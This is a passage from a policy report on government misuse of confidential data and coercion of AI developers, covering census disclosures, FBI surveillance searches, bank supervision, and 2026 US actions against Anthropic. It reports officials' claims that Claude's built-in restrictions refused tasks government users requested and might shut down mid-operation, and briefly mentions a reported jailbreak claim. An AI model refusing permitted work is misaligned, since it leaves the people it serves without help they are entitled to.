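Americans' answers to the 1940 census were confidential by law, a protection that Anderson and Seltzer (2006) trace to a 1929 statute. In March 1942, three months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress set that protection aside by passing the Second War Powers Act, which let the Commerce Secretary give census records to other agencies for use in the war. The Census Bureau had helped lobby for the change, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). The provision expired in 1947.

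In 2000, the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found that the Census Bureau had given officials block-by-block figures showing where Japanese Americans lived in seven states, including California and Arizona. They suspected that it had also handed over names but could not yet prove it. They later proved that the bureau had given names to the Secret Service, which asked in August 1943 for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C., while investigating reported threats to President Roosevelt.

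Scientific American's *Confirmed* describes how the two researchers documented the request. The Census Bureau had no record of such a disclosure, so they searched the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, who handled other agencies' requests for census data, and found copies of a memo from the Treasury Secretary. The press reported their findings in March 2007, more than 63 years after the request. If the clerk's office had thrown away its old correspondence, the bureau's denials might still stand.

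The disclosures were legal, and Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, reports that the researchers themselves said the bureau broke no law. Since Congress had authorized the new purpose, the case may not count as misuse as this report defines it, although no court reviewed the release of the names. It is still a failure of checks, because people had answered the census under one set of rules and the government changed the rules afterward. The change also affected companies. In a paper on business data, Anderson and Seltzer describe two 1942 statutes that altered how confidentiality worked. In a crisis, Congress could likewise vote to remove a promise to keep a developer's test results confidential.

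### The FBI's searches of Section 702 data

Section 702 is a 2008 surveillance law that let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual court order for each target. When those foreigners write to Americans, the Americans' messages also end up in the government's databases. FBI staff may search the data for an American's name only if they have specific reason to expect the search to find foreign intelligence. A secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, approves the rules.

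For the first several years, Justice Department audits found no significant problems. Around 2016, auditors began to find many more improper searches, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practices violated the statute and the Constitution. The violations continued in 2020 and 2021, when FBI staff improperly searched for people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

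A court opinion made public in May 2023 found that the FBI had misused an intelligence database in about 278,000 searches. The Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023) dates the searches to between 2020 and early 2021, while *FBI misused intelligence database in 278,000 searches, court says* refers to 2016 to 2020.

The number of violations is a poor measure of bad intent. Many FBI employees misunderstood the rules, and until 2021 the software included Section 702 data in a search unless the user opted out. One mistaken search of a long list could produce thousands of violations. But according to Just Security's *The FISA Court's Section 702 Opinions, Part II*, in 2018 the court also considered searches that FBI employees had run for improper personal purposes.

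Congress tightened the rules in April 2024, and compliance at first appeared high. Over the next year, auditors reviewed 9,089 searches for information about Americans and found that 127, or 1.4%, broke the rules. Of the 68 that lacked a proper basis, 37 were typing errors. The inspector general relied on the auditors' judgments rather than reviewing the searches independently.

That rate left out an unknown number of searches. The FBI had been using a "filtering" tool that let staff search the same data without recording a reason or getting approval, and nobody counted or audited those searches. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) says Justice Department overseers learned of the tool in August 2024 and the department reported shutting it down in early 2025. The center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, concludes that the true number of searches in 2024 is probably unknowable.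 Its surveillance expert, Goitein (2026), made the same point about the rate of violations in testimony in January 2026. Press reports say the FBI then used a second tool of the same kind, and that the NSA and the CIA have similar ones.

The latest evidence is a surveillance court opinion that is still secret. The court issued it on 17 March 2026 and found "major compliance problems", according to a speech in the Congressional Record (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, who has read the opinion, told colleagues in a letter that it describes serious abuses affecting Americans' rights. Wyden (2026) also wrote that searches in the category covering politicians, activists and journalists more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI refused to explain why. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the increase reflects abuse, since some of those searches may have protected their subjects.

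Congress failed to renew Section 702 in June (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, 2026). By late September, the administration was almost two weeks past a statutory deadline for declassifying the FISA court's March opinion (Baratta, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, 2026). On 24 November, the privacy group EPIC sued for the opinion's release. EPIC says the court's order is now the only legal document allowing the surveillance to continue.

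Internal auditors, not journalists or victims, found most of the FBI's violations. In his report, the inspector general credits oversight with exposing the problems and leading to reforms, but he also describes how fragile that oversight is. The FBI's own audit office had long been understaffed, and in March 2025 its employees learned that the office would lose its separate status and the senior post that led it.

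### Bank supervisors and lawful businesses

Bank examiners see confidential records and have broad power to criticize how a bank operates. In 2013 members of Congress began to complain that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises thousands of banks, was using its position to cut off bank services to lawful businesses such as payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans. They connected this to Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department campaign against banks and payment companies that served fraudulent merchants.

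Two official inquiries reached different conclusions. The House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'* (2014) found that the agency had targeted legal industries. It cited internal documents in which senior staff showed personal hostility to payday lending, and said the FDIC had intended its published list of "high-risk" merchants to influence banks' decisions.

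*The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach to Institutions* (2015), by the agency's Office of Inspector General, examined 23 banks and found no evidence that the FDIC had used the list to target them. It called the FDIC's part in the Justice Department campaign "inconsequential" and cleared five officials of pursuing personal or political agendas.

However, the inspector general did find that FDIC staff had privately used "moral suasion", meaning informal persuasion by a regulator, to discourage banks from working with payday lenders. The agency went further against three banks that offered loans secured by customers' expected tax refunds. In one case, hundreds of examiners made unannounced visits to 250 tax preparers in 36 states to gather the evidence needed to force the bank to stop. All three banks had left the business by April 2012. In a later report, quoted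 in the Federalist Society's *When Bank Supervision Steps Out of Bounds*, the inspector general said that the FDIC had caused them to leave.

It is uncertain whether any of this was misuse. The inspector general concluded that the FDIC had acted within its legal powers, and a supervisor who thinks a loan is unsafe is allowed to use confidential knowledge to discourage it. Still, this is the closest of the four cases to AI oversight, because a regulator with confidential access privately let companies know what it wanted, and companies that depended on its goodwill mostly complied. The dispute became public because members of Congress demanded documents. Gannon (2025) told the Senate Banking Committee in February 2025 that bank regulators had run a second such campaign, but this is an allegation, not an official finding.

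### Why the record gives no reliable rate

The fourth premise is only that checks sometimes fail, and the four cases are enough to support it. We can't use them to estimate how often checks fail, because they are famous for going wrong. A fair estimate would also have to include confidential systems that officials have used properly, which are hard to identify.

The modern census may have kept individual answers private. In the 2004 controversy that revived interest in its wartime records, the Census Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security figures by zip code for people of Arab ancestry, rather than a list of names. But in 1999 the bureau's wartime record also looked better than it was, because nobody had yet found the evidence in another department's files. Similarly, in 2018 the surveillance court contrasted the FBI with the CIA and the NSA, which already made their staff write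 down a reason for each search of an American's messages. The press now reports that the CIA and the NSA both have tools that bypass the rules.

The number of known abuses depends on how many occur and how many are discovered. Suppose investigators know of abuse in 4 of 100 confidential systems. The true rate is 4% if they detect every case, but 40% if they detect only one in ten. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and detection probably varies a great deal between agencies. The FDIC's inspector general could not say how often the agency had written to banks to discourage payment services for payday lenders, because the FDIC did not keep a central record of its letters.

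Abuses are also hard to count because they vary so much in size. A search for 19,000 donors can count as one decision or as 19,000 violations, and giving the Secret Service a single list of names may have done more harm than thousands of typing errors.

A short clean record is weak evidence that a system is safe. The FBI's searches looked clean for about eight years before auditors noticed a serious problem. The first US agreements to test frontier models date only from August 2024.

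## Coercing AI developers

An official who wants something from an AI developer can ask for it privately and mention what may happen if the company refuses. The company is under pressure to comply if the official has a legal power that would seriously harm it, and if it can't wait for a court to decide whether using that power would be lawful. In 2026 the US government used such powers against Anthropic twice, once in a dispute over how the military could use its models and once in a dispute over who could use them. Officials relied very little on privileged information in the military dispute, but in the dispute over access they acted on a security report from another company.

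### Why a company may give in even if it would win

Suppose meeting a demand would cost a developer $500 million, and refusing would cost it $100 million a month until a court stops the government's action. If a ruling takes six months, resisting costs $600 million even if the company is certain to win, so giving in is cheaper. If a judge suspends the action after one month, resisting costs only $100 million, so the company should fight. The company usually can't recover its losses afterward, because the Administrative Procedure Act, under which companies challenge most federal decisions, lets courts cancel an agency's action but not award damages.

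Uncertainty about the outcome also favors the government. If the company has a 50% chance of losing, and losing would cost it another $1 billion, the expected cost of fighting rises to $600 million, even with a suspension after one month.

Government pressure costs a developer more per month just before a launch or a sale of shares. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic was preparing to go public during its fight with the Pentagon and said the Pentagon's action had cost it billions of dollars in business and hurt its reputation before the offering. Officials did not need privileged information to know about the planned offering.

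### The government's tools

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of sensitive computer systems. Congress created the power in 2010, in what is now Section 3252 of the military code, because it worried that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. The law defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the defense secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agencies a similar power, whose use companies can challenge directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

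Under the Defense Production Act, the president can order a company to accept government contracts and fill them before its other work. Willful refusal is a crime. Officials have mostly used this power to obtain physical goods, and no court has settled whether the government could use it to force a developer to drop limits on how a customer uses its software. The Commerce Department's rules under the act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale". A developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, but the government could reply that a policy negotiated with a single customer is not a regular term.

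An export-control directive requires a license before a technology can go abroad. US rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. A machine-tool manufacturer under such an order could keep selling to American factories, but a developer whose model runs on its own servers may be unable to check every user's nationality and so may have to cut off everyone. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules for court review of agency actions, although a company can still argue that a directive violates the Constitution.

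The government can also stop buying from a developer. It has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, so this is the easiest tool to defend in court. It may also be the weakest against a large developer, unless officials persuade the company's other customers to leave too.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out the undisputed history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

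In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also believed that AI enabled new forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

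Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

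Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" on social media, ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

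Hegseth signed the formal decision afterward, on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the day before. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth's announcement went much further than the law. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers said in court the designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, or even from using it under a general license to write software for a Pentagon system. By then, the announcement had led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner to switch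 to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

### The case for the Pentagon and the case for Anthropic

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon phone them in real time for permission to cross one of the company's red lines. If that account is accurate, a commander might have had to wait for the company's approval in the middle of an operation.

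The government also argued that it could not trust Claude. The model's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials cannot fully inspect a model, so they must rely partly on the people who trained it. The government said Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a future version.

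Anthropic replied that its two prohibitions had been in place for two years without any official treating them as a security risk. They existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means to enforce them. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. Amodei had offered to help with the transition if officials still preferred another supplier.

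Judge Lin saw a contradiction in Hegseth's threats, because using the Defense Production Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger. The government could fairly answer that Claude was useful without the restrictions and risky with them, so it could solve the same problem by either forcing Anthropic to drop them or excluding Claude. That answer does not explain why the Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude, or why an arms manufacturer's accountants could not use it for unrelated work.

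### Two conflicting rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used both statutes, and it filed on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in wartime procurement (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

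The final decisions came in August and September. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing the opinion. Former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google had filed briefs supporting Anthropic in that case.

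| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Section 3252 (2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | The Pentagon had "ample support" for thinking so |
| Why did officials act? | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term they thought essential |
| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
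| Result | Struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans | Left the exclusion in force |

The judges disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon's judgment. By the time Judge Lin ruled, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. She concluded that the government's only remaining argument was about "trust", which officials had lost because of what the company told the press. Katsas gave more weight to the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, and wrote that the president and the defense secretary must weigh such risks. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", while the dissenter, Judge Karen Henderson, accused Hegseth of overreach, according to Bloomberg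 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the law could affect other developers, because if a supplier counts as a risk for insisting on limits that officials dislike, the government can threaten any developer that has a usage policy. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress's words describe a different kind of threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic, argues that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a risk. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

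Because the rulings concern different statutes, both can stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Judge Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the requirement that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

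### The First Amendment rule against official threats

The First Amendment bars officials from using threats to suppress speech they could not lawfully ban. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the books, although nobody had prosecuted him. The Supreme Court held that this informal pressure was unconstitutional censorship.

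In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously applied the same rule to a financial regulator. Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, had allegedly told insurers that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the NRA, a gun-rights group. The Court held that officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not act in a way that a reasonable person would understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The case went back to a lower court, which held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from paying damages.

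Hegseth's order to military contractors resembles both cases, because he tried to hurt a company by frightening the businesses it depended on. Judge Lin cited *Vullo* when she rejected the government's claim that a dispute about contract terms could not involve speech. She asked whether Anthropic had spoken on a public issue, whether the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and whether the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. Once Anthropic had shown all three, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same actions even if Anthropic had not spoken.

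Protection against retaliation for speech is weaker when the government acts as a customer. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court extended this protection to contractors but told courts to weigh it against the government's interest in running its operations well. Judge Lin thought this balancing did not apply, because Hegseth and Trump had done far more than end a contract. The D.C. Circuit majority found no retaliation, because in its view officials had objected to Anthropic's refusal of a term and not to the company's support for AI regulation. But Anthropic expressed its views on surveillance partly by refusing the term, so punishing the refusal can also discourage the opinion.

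Courts also defer to officials on national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court said that such concerns do not justify "abdication of the judicial role", but it accepted the government's assessment of the danger and upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even peaceful help. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld an executive order on federal unions despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points. The judges found that President Trump would have issued the order anyway for security reasons.

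These limits would give careful officials an advantage. Much of the evidence of retaliation in Judge Lin's ruling came from Trump's and Hegseth's own posts and from a memo complaining about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A private threat backed by classified test results would leave far less evidence.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

Anthropic's next conflict with the government began while both lawsuits were in progress. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, required a license for use anywhere outside the United States and by any foreign national inside it. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports that the letter threatened financial and civil penalties. Late that night, Anthropic cut off every customer, American and foreign,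 to be sure of complying. The company called the directive a misunderstanding.

An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or get it to ignore its safeguards. The government asked Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models. Anthropic did not agree, and the directive followed. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its defenses, which might take a few weeks.

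Some access returned on 26 June, and the Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. Anthropic reportedly agreed to share information with the government afterward. If the government made this a condition for restoring access, it used coercion to get more information. Developers may then find it harder to treat later requests as voluntary.

The government had a plausible reason to act. A model that can find flaws in software is more dangerous if users can remove its safeguards, and officials knew of a claim that someone had done so. They made a request before issuing an order. The restrictions ended within the few weeks the official had predicted, which fits a temporary security measure better than a punishment.

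However, an export control was a poor fit for the problem. The directive restricted only foreign users, but an American criminal could exploit a jailbreak just as easily. Officials may have chosen an export control because they had no clear power to halt a release at home, since the executive order signed ten days earlier had left testing voluntary.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that filed briefs supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, doubts that the danger justified the response. EFF argues that rival models had similar abilities to attack computer systems and faced no export controls, and that the shutdown deprived defenders of the best tools for finding flaws. It also cites its 1990s challenge to export controls on encryption, which helped establish that computer code can be protected speech. That precedent could help a developer in court, but it is less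 clear that it covers a model's weights, which no person writes or reads as code, or customers' access to a model on a company's servers.

### How far either case depended on privileged information

As a customer, the Pentagon had some nonpublic information about Anthropic. Michael's case for the designation drew on private negotiations and on a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The government's lawyers also cited prompts that Claude had refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But Anthropic's refusal of the "all lawful uses" clause was public, and Hegseth could have made the same threats without knowing anything else. By the dependence test, this was mainly ordinary coercion.

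The purpose test is less conclusive. A customer may use what it learns about a supplier to decide whether to keep buying. If Judge Lin is right that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, they used that information for an improper purpose. That would be misuse, though a small part of a larger abuse of power. If the D.C. Circuit is right, officials used the information for the purpose that justified their having it.

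The June directive depended much more on nonpublic information. According to the official, the department acted because of the other company's report. That report was privileged, even though it did not come from a testing agreement, because governments receive such reports as overseers of security. The official did not mention any results from the Commerce Department's testing agreement with Anthropic. Officials who restrict a model because of a security report are using the report for its intended purpose. The directive would be misuse if officials used the report as an excuse to punish Anthropic, but the public evidence does not establish that they did.

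The source of the report creates a different risk. A competitor of Anthropic gains customers when Anthropic's models go offline, so it has a reason to exaggerate its findings. The government's own testers could have checked the claim first. Without that check, a competitor could use the government to hurt a rival, even if no official intends it.

Neither action was clearly even-handed. The government conceded that Claude posed no greater technical risk than other opaque models, yet the Pentagon designated only Anthropic. Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, so no friendly company had made the same refusal and could serve as a comparison. In June, according to EFF, the government restricted Anthropic's models and left comparable ones alone. But it also asked OpenAI to limit a release that month, and Anthropic had declined to pause, so officials may have been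 responding to the refusal rather than the company's politics. Still, other developers will have noticed that twice in four months, a developer that refused a request received an order that threatened much of its business.

The Pentagon's action does better on the review test than the June directive. Two courts examined the government's reasons, and one suspended most of the measures within a month of Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. But the exclusion under the 2018 act stayed in force for the almost seven months that Anthropic waited for the D.C. Circuit to rule on it. The June directive lasted 18 days, one day longer than Judge Lin had needed to issue an emergency order in March. Since ordinary court review does not cover most export-control decisions, officials could issue a similar directive when it would harm a developer most, then withdraw it a few weeks later, before a judge has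 ruled on their reasons.

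## Taking control of an AI company

The June directive took Anthropic's newest models off the market for 18 days, but Anthropic still owned them, chose its own executives and decided what to build next. A government that wanted to make those decisions itself would have to take control of the company, either by legal force or by buying a stake in it.

### From soft nationalization to full ownership

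Nationalization usually means that a government takes over both ownership and management of a company. In *Soft Nationalization* (August 2024), Cheng and Katzke call this total nationalization and consider it unlikely for American AI. Google and Microsoft are each worth more than a trillion dollars, and their AI work is hard to separate from the rest of their business. American officials also tend to believe that private competition produces faster progress than a state project would. Cheng and Katzke instead expect soft nationalization, in which the government gradually gains control of developers, using whatever combination of tools meets its security concerns at the time.

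One paper lists thirteen sets of tools a government could use to control an AI company, each ranging from mild to severe. Oversight might begin with early access to models and end with officials stationed permanently inside a lab. The government might first send advisers, then take seats on the board, and finally appoint the executives. It could also require approval for large training runs, demand security clearances for researchers, or decide which companies get computing power.

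A reader of the post objected that ordinary contracts and monitoring are not soft nationalization, and a reply on the post's behalf agreed. If they were, every safety test would count as the start of a takeover. The term fits better once officials can make decisions that the company used to make.

The Cairo Review also predicts that government control would grow in stages. The government would first learn what developers are doing, then gain a say over which models they release and to whom, and then tie their work to its own through classified projects and priority access to hardware. Formal nationalization would become a serious option only if those stages failed or a crisis occurred.

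A government can own part of a company without controlling it, or control a company without owning it.

| Arrangement | What the government owns | What it controls | US example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | A small part of the stock | Little, formally | Intel, 2025 |
| Golden share | One special share | A veto over some decisions | U.S. Steel, 2025 |
| Majority stake | More than half of the voting stock | The board, and so the executives | General Motors, 2009 |
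| Full acquisition | All the stock | Everything | Conrail, formed from bankrupt railroads, 1976 |
| Seizure of operations | Nothing | The running of the business | Steel mills, 1952 |

### Buying a stake

In August 2025 the US government acquired 433 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion and became its largest single shareholder, according to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026). Much of the money came from grants the government had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. In return for the shares, the government also gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested 27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026).

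Intel gave up the stake under pressure. President Trump had called for the company to fire its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, who then hurried to the White House to repair relations, according to the Cato Institute's *Uncle Sam Shareholder*. The government also obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in exchange for approving its merger with Nippon Steel. The share lets officials veto plant closures and some other decisions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Within months, the administration used it to intervene when U.S. Steel planned to pause steel production at an Illinois plant, even though the company meant to keep paying the workers. A golden share in an AI company could give officials a veto over model releases.

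By late October 2026 the US government had stakes in 40 companies, according to *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (DeHaven, 2026). The legal basis for these deals is doubtful. *The Government's Unprecedented Equity Portfolio Has a Distressingly Weak Legal Foundation* (Lincicome, 2026) argues that there is a "complete lack of explicit legal authority" for them. But Peter Harrell, quoted in *Intel and the New State Capitalism* (LPE Project), thinks the government has "colorable" authority, meaning a plausible legal argument. *National Security and the New Command Economy* (Eichensehr and Deeks, 2026) calls the administration's recent interventions in companies "unusual and occasionally illegal".

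A court may never settle the question, because a company that agreed to a deal has little reason to sue, and its shareholders may not be able to. In the 2008 financial crisis, the US government demanded 79.9% of the insurer AIG in return for an $85 billion loan. In 2015 a trial judge held that officials had no power to demand the stock, but awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would otherwise have gone bankrupt. In 2017 an appeals court threw out that finding because the claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. If an AI developer agreed under heavy pressure to sell a stake, there might likewise be nobody both able and willing to challenge the sale.

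### The 2026 proposals for stakes in AI developers

In the first week of June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump both floated public ownership of AI developers. Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would give a public fund 50% of the voting shares of US AI companies. The companies would hand over the shares as a one-time tax, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake*.

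Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that Trump described a concept in which "pieces could be given to the American public". White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that might pay dividends to households.

By July, the stake under discussion at OpenAI was 5%, though a source told Axios that the talks were "very preliminary" (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). OpenAI hoped other developers would contribute similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. A 5% stake would give the government almost no formal power, but it would create a financial interest in the models the government oversees. With half of the voting shares, the government could block any ordinary shareholder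 vote. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that developers want the government as a shareholder to insure themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit.

No deal with a frontier developer appears to have followed, and the politics have since become less favorable to one. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and plan to investigate companies that sought the president's favor, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Eye Trump's Stakes in Companies* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who was in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee if Democrats won, had already questioned the Intel deal. But DeHaven points out that some Democrats want a permanent federal body to hold such stakes, so the practice could outlast the administration.

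### Whether a president could seize a developer

If an AI developer refused to sell, the president probably could not seize the company without authorization from Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies still owned the mills, and company presidents kept running them, but on the government's behalf. Less than eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorized the seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize companies in labor disputes but rejected the idea.

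Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Seizing an AI developer would fall between silence and opposition. Congress has not passed a law on it, but in 1953 it let presidents' power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act lapse. The Cairo Review notes that a recent draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. A law that authorized such measures could give a president the power Truman lacked.

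The *Youngstown* decision protects an AI developer less well than it protected the steel companies, which got their mills back when they won. Officials who ran a developer for eight weeks could copy its weights and learn its methods, and no court order could fully undo that.

### What the government would have to pay

Even if Congress authorized a seizure, the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause would require the government to pay "just compensation". This is normally fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The clause also limits takings to "public use", but since *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) courts have accepted almost any public purpose.

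*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that a government might be able to take control of Anthropic for much less than the company is worth. Porcaro imagines a company with 100 million shares, each worth $2. Taking all of them would cost $200 million, but a majority of the votes is enough to choose the directors and, through them, the executives. The government could therefore control the company by taking 51 million shares for $102 million. The remaining shareholders might sue, but they would have a weaker case if the government ran the business as before.

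In many technology companies, voting power is separate from financial ownership. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but has 61% of the votes, and a nonprofit with 26% of OpenAI's stock appoints its whole board. Anthropic, which went public nine days after Porcaro's article appeared, goes further, with two shares that carry voting power but no claim on the company's economic value. A trust controls one "Class T" share, which elects a majority of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds one "Class F" share, which has 50.1% of the voting power.

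The founders' share structure protects them from a hostile buyer, who would not control Anthropic even after buying every other share for around $1.4 trillion, the valuation the company was seeking. But a government could take control by seizing only the two special shares. Porcaro suggests that the compensation might be "well south of" $1.4 trillion, because those two shares are worth almost nothing as investments.

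The amount a court would award is very uncertain. Nobody trades the two shares, so they have no market price. Courts generally base the award on what the owner has lost, not what the government has gained, so the founders could not demand more just because officials badly want the company. But they could argue that they have lost something worth billions, because a private buyer would pay that much for control.

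The other shareholders could argue that the government had taken their property too. Porcaro thinks their case may be surprisingly weak. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its mission ahead of profit, and it warns investors in its filing that the trust may act against their financial interests. But that warning is about a private trust with a stated mission, and a court might not apply it to a government with other aims.

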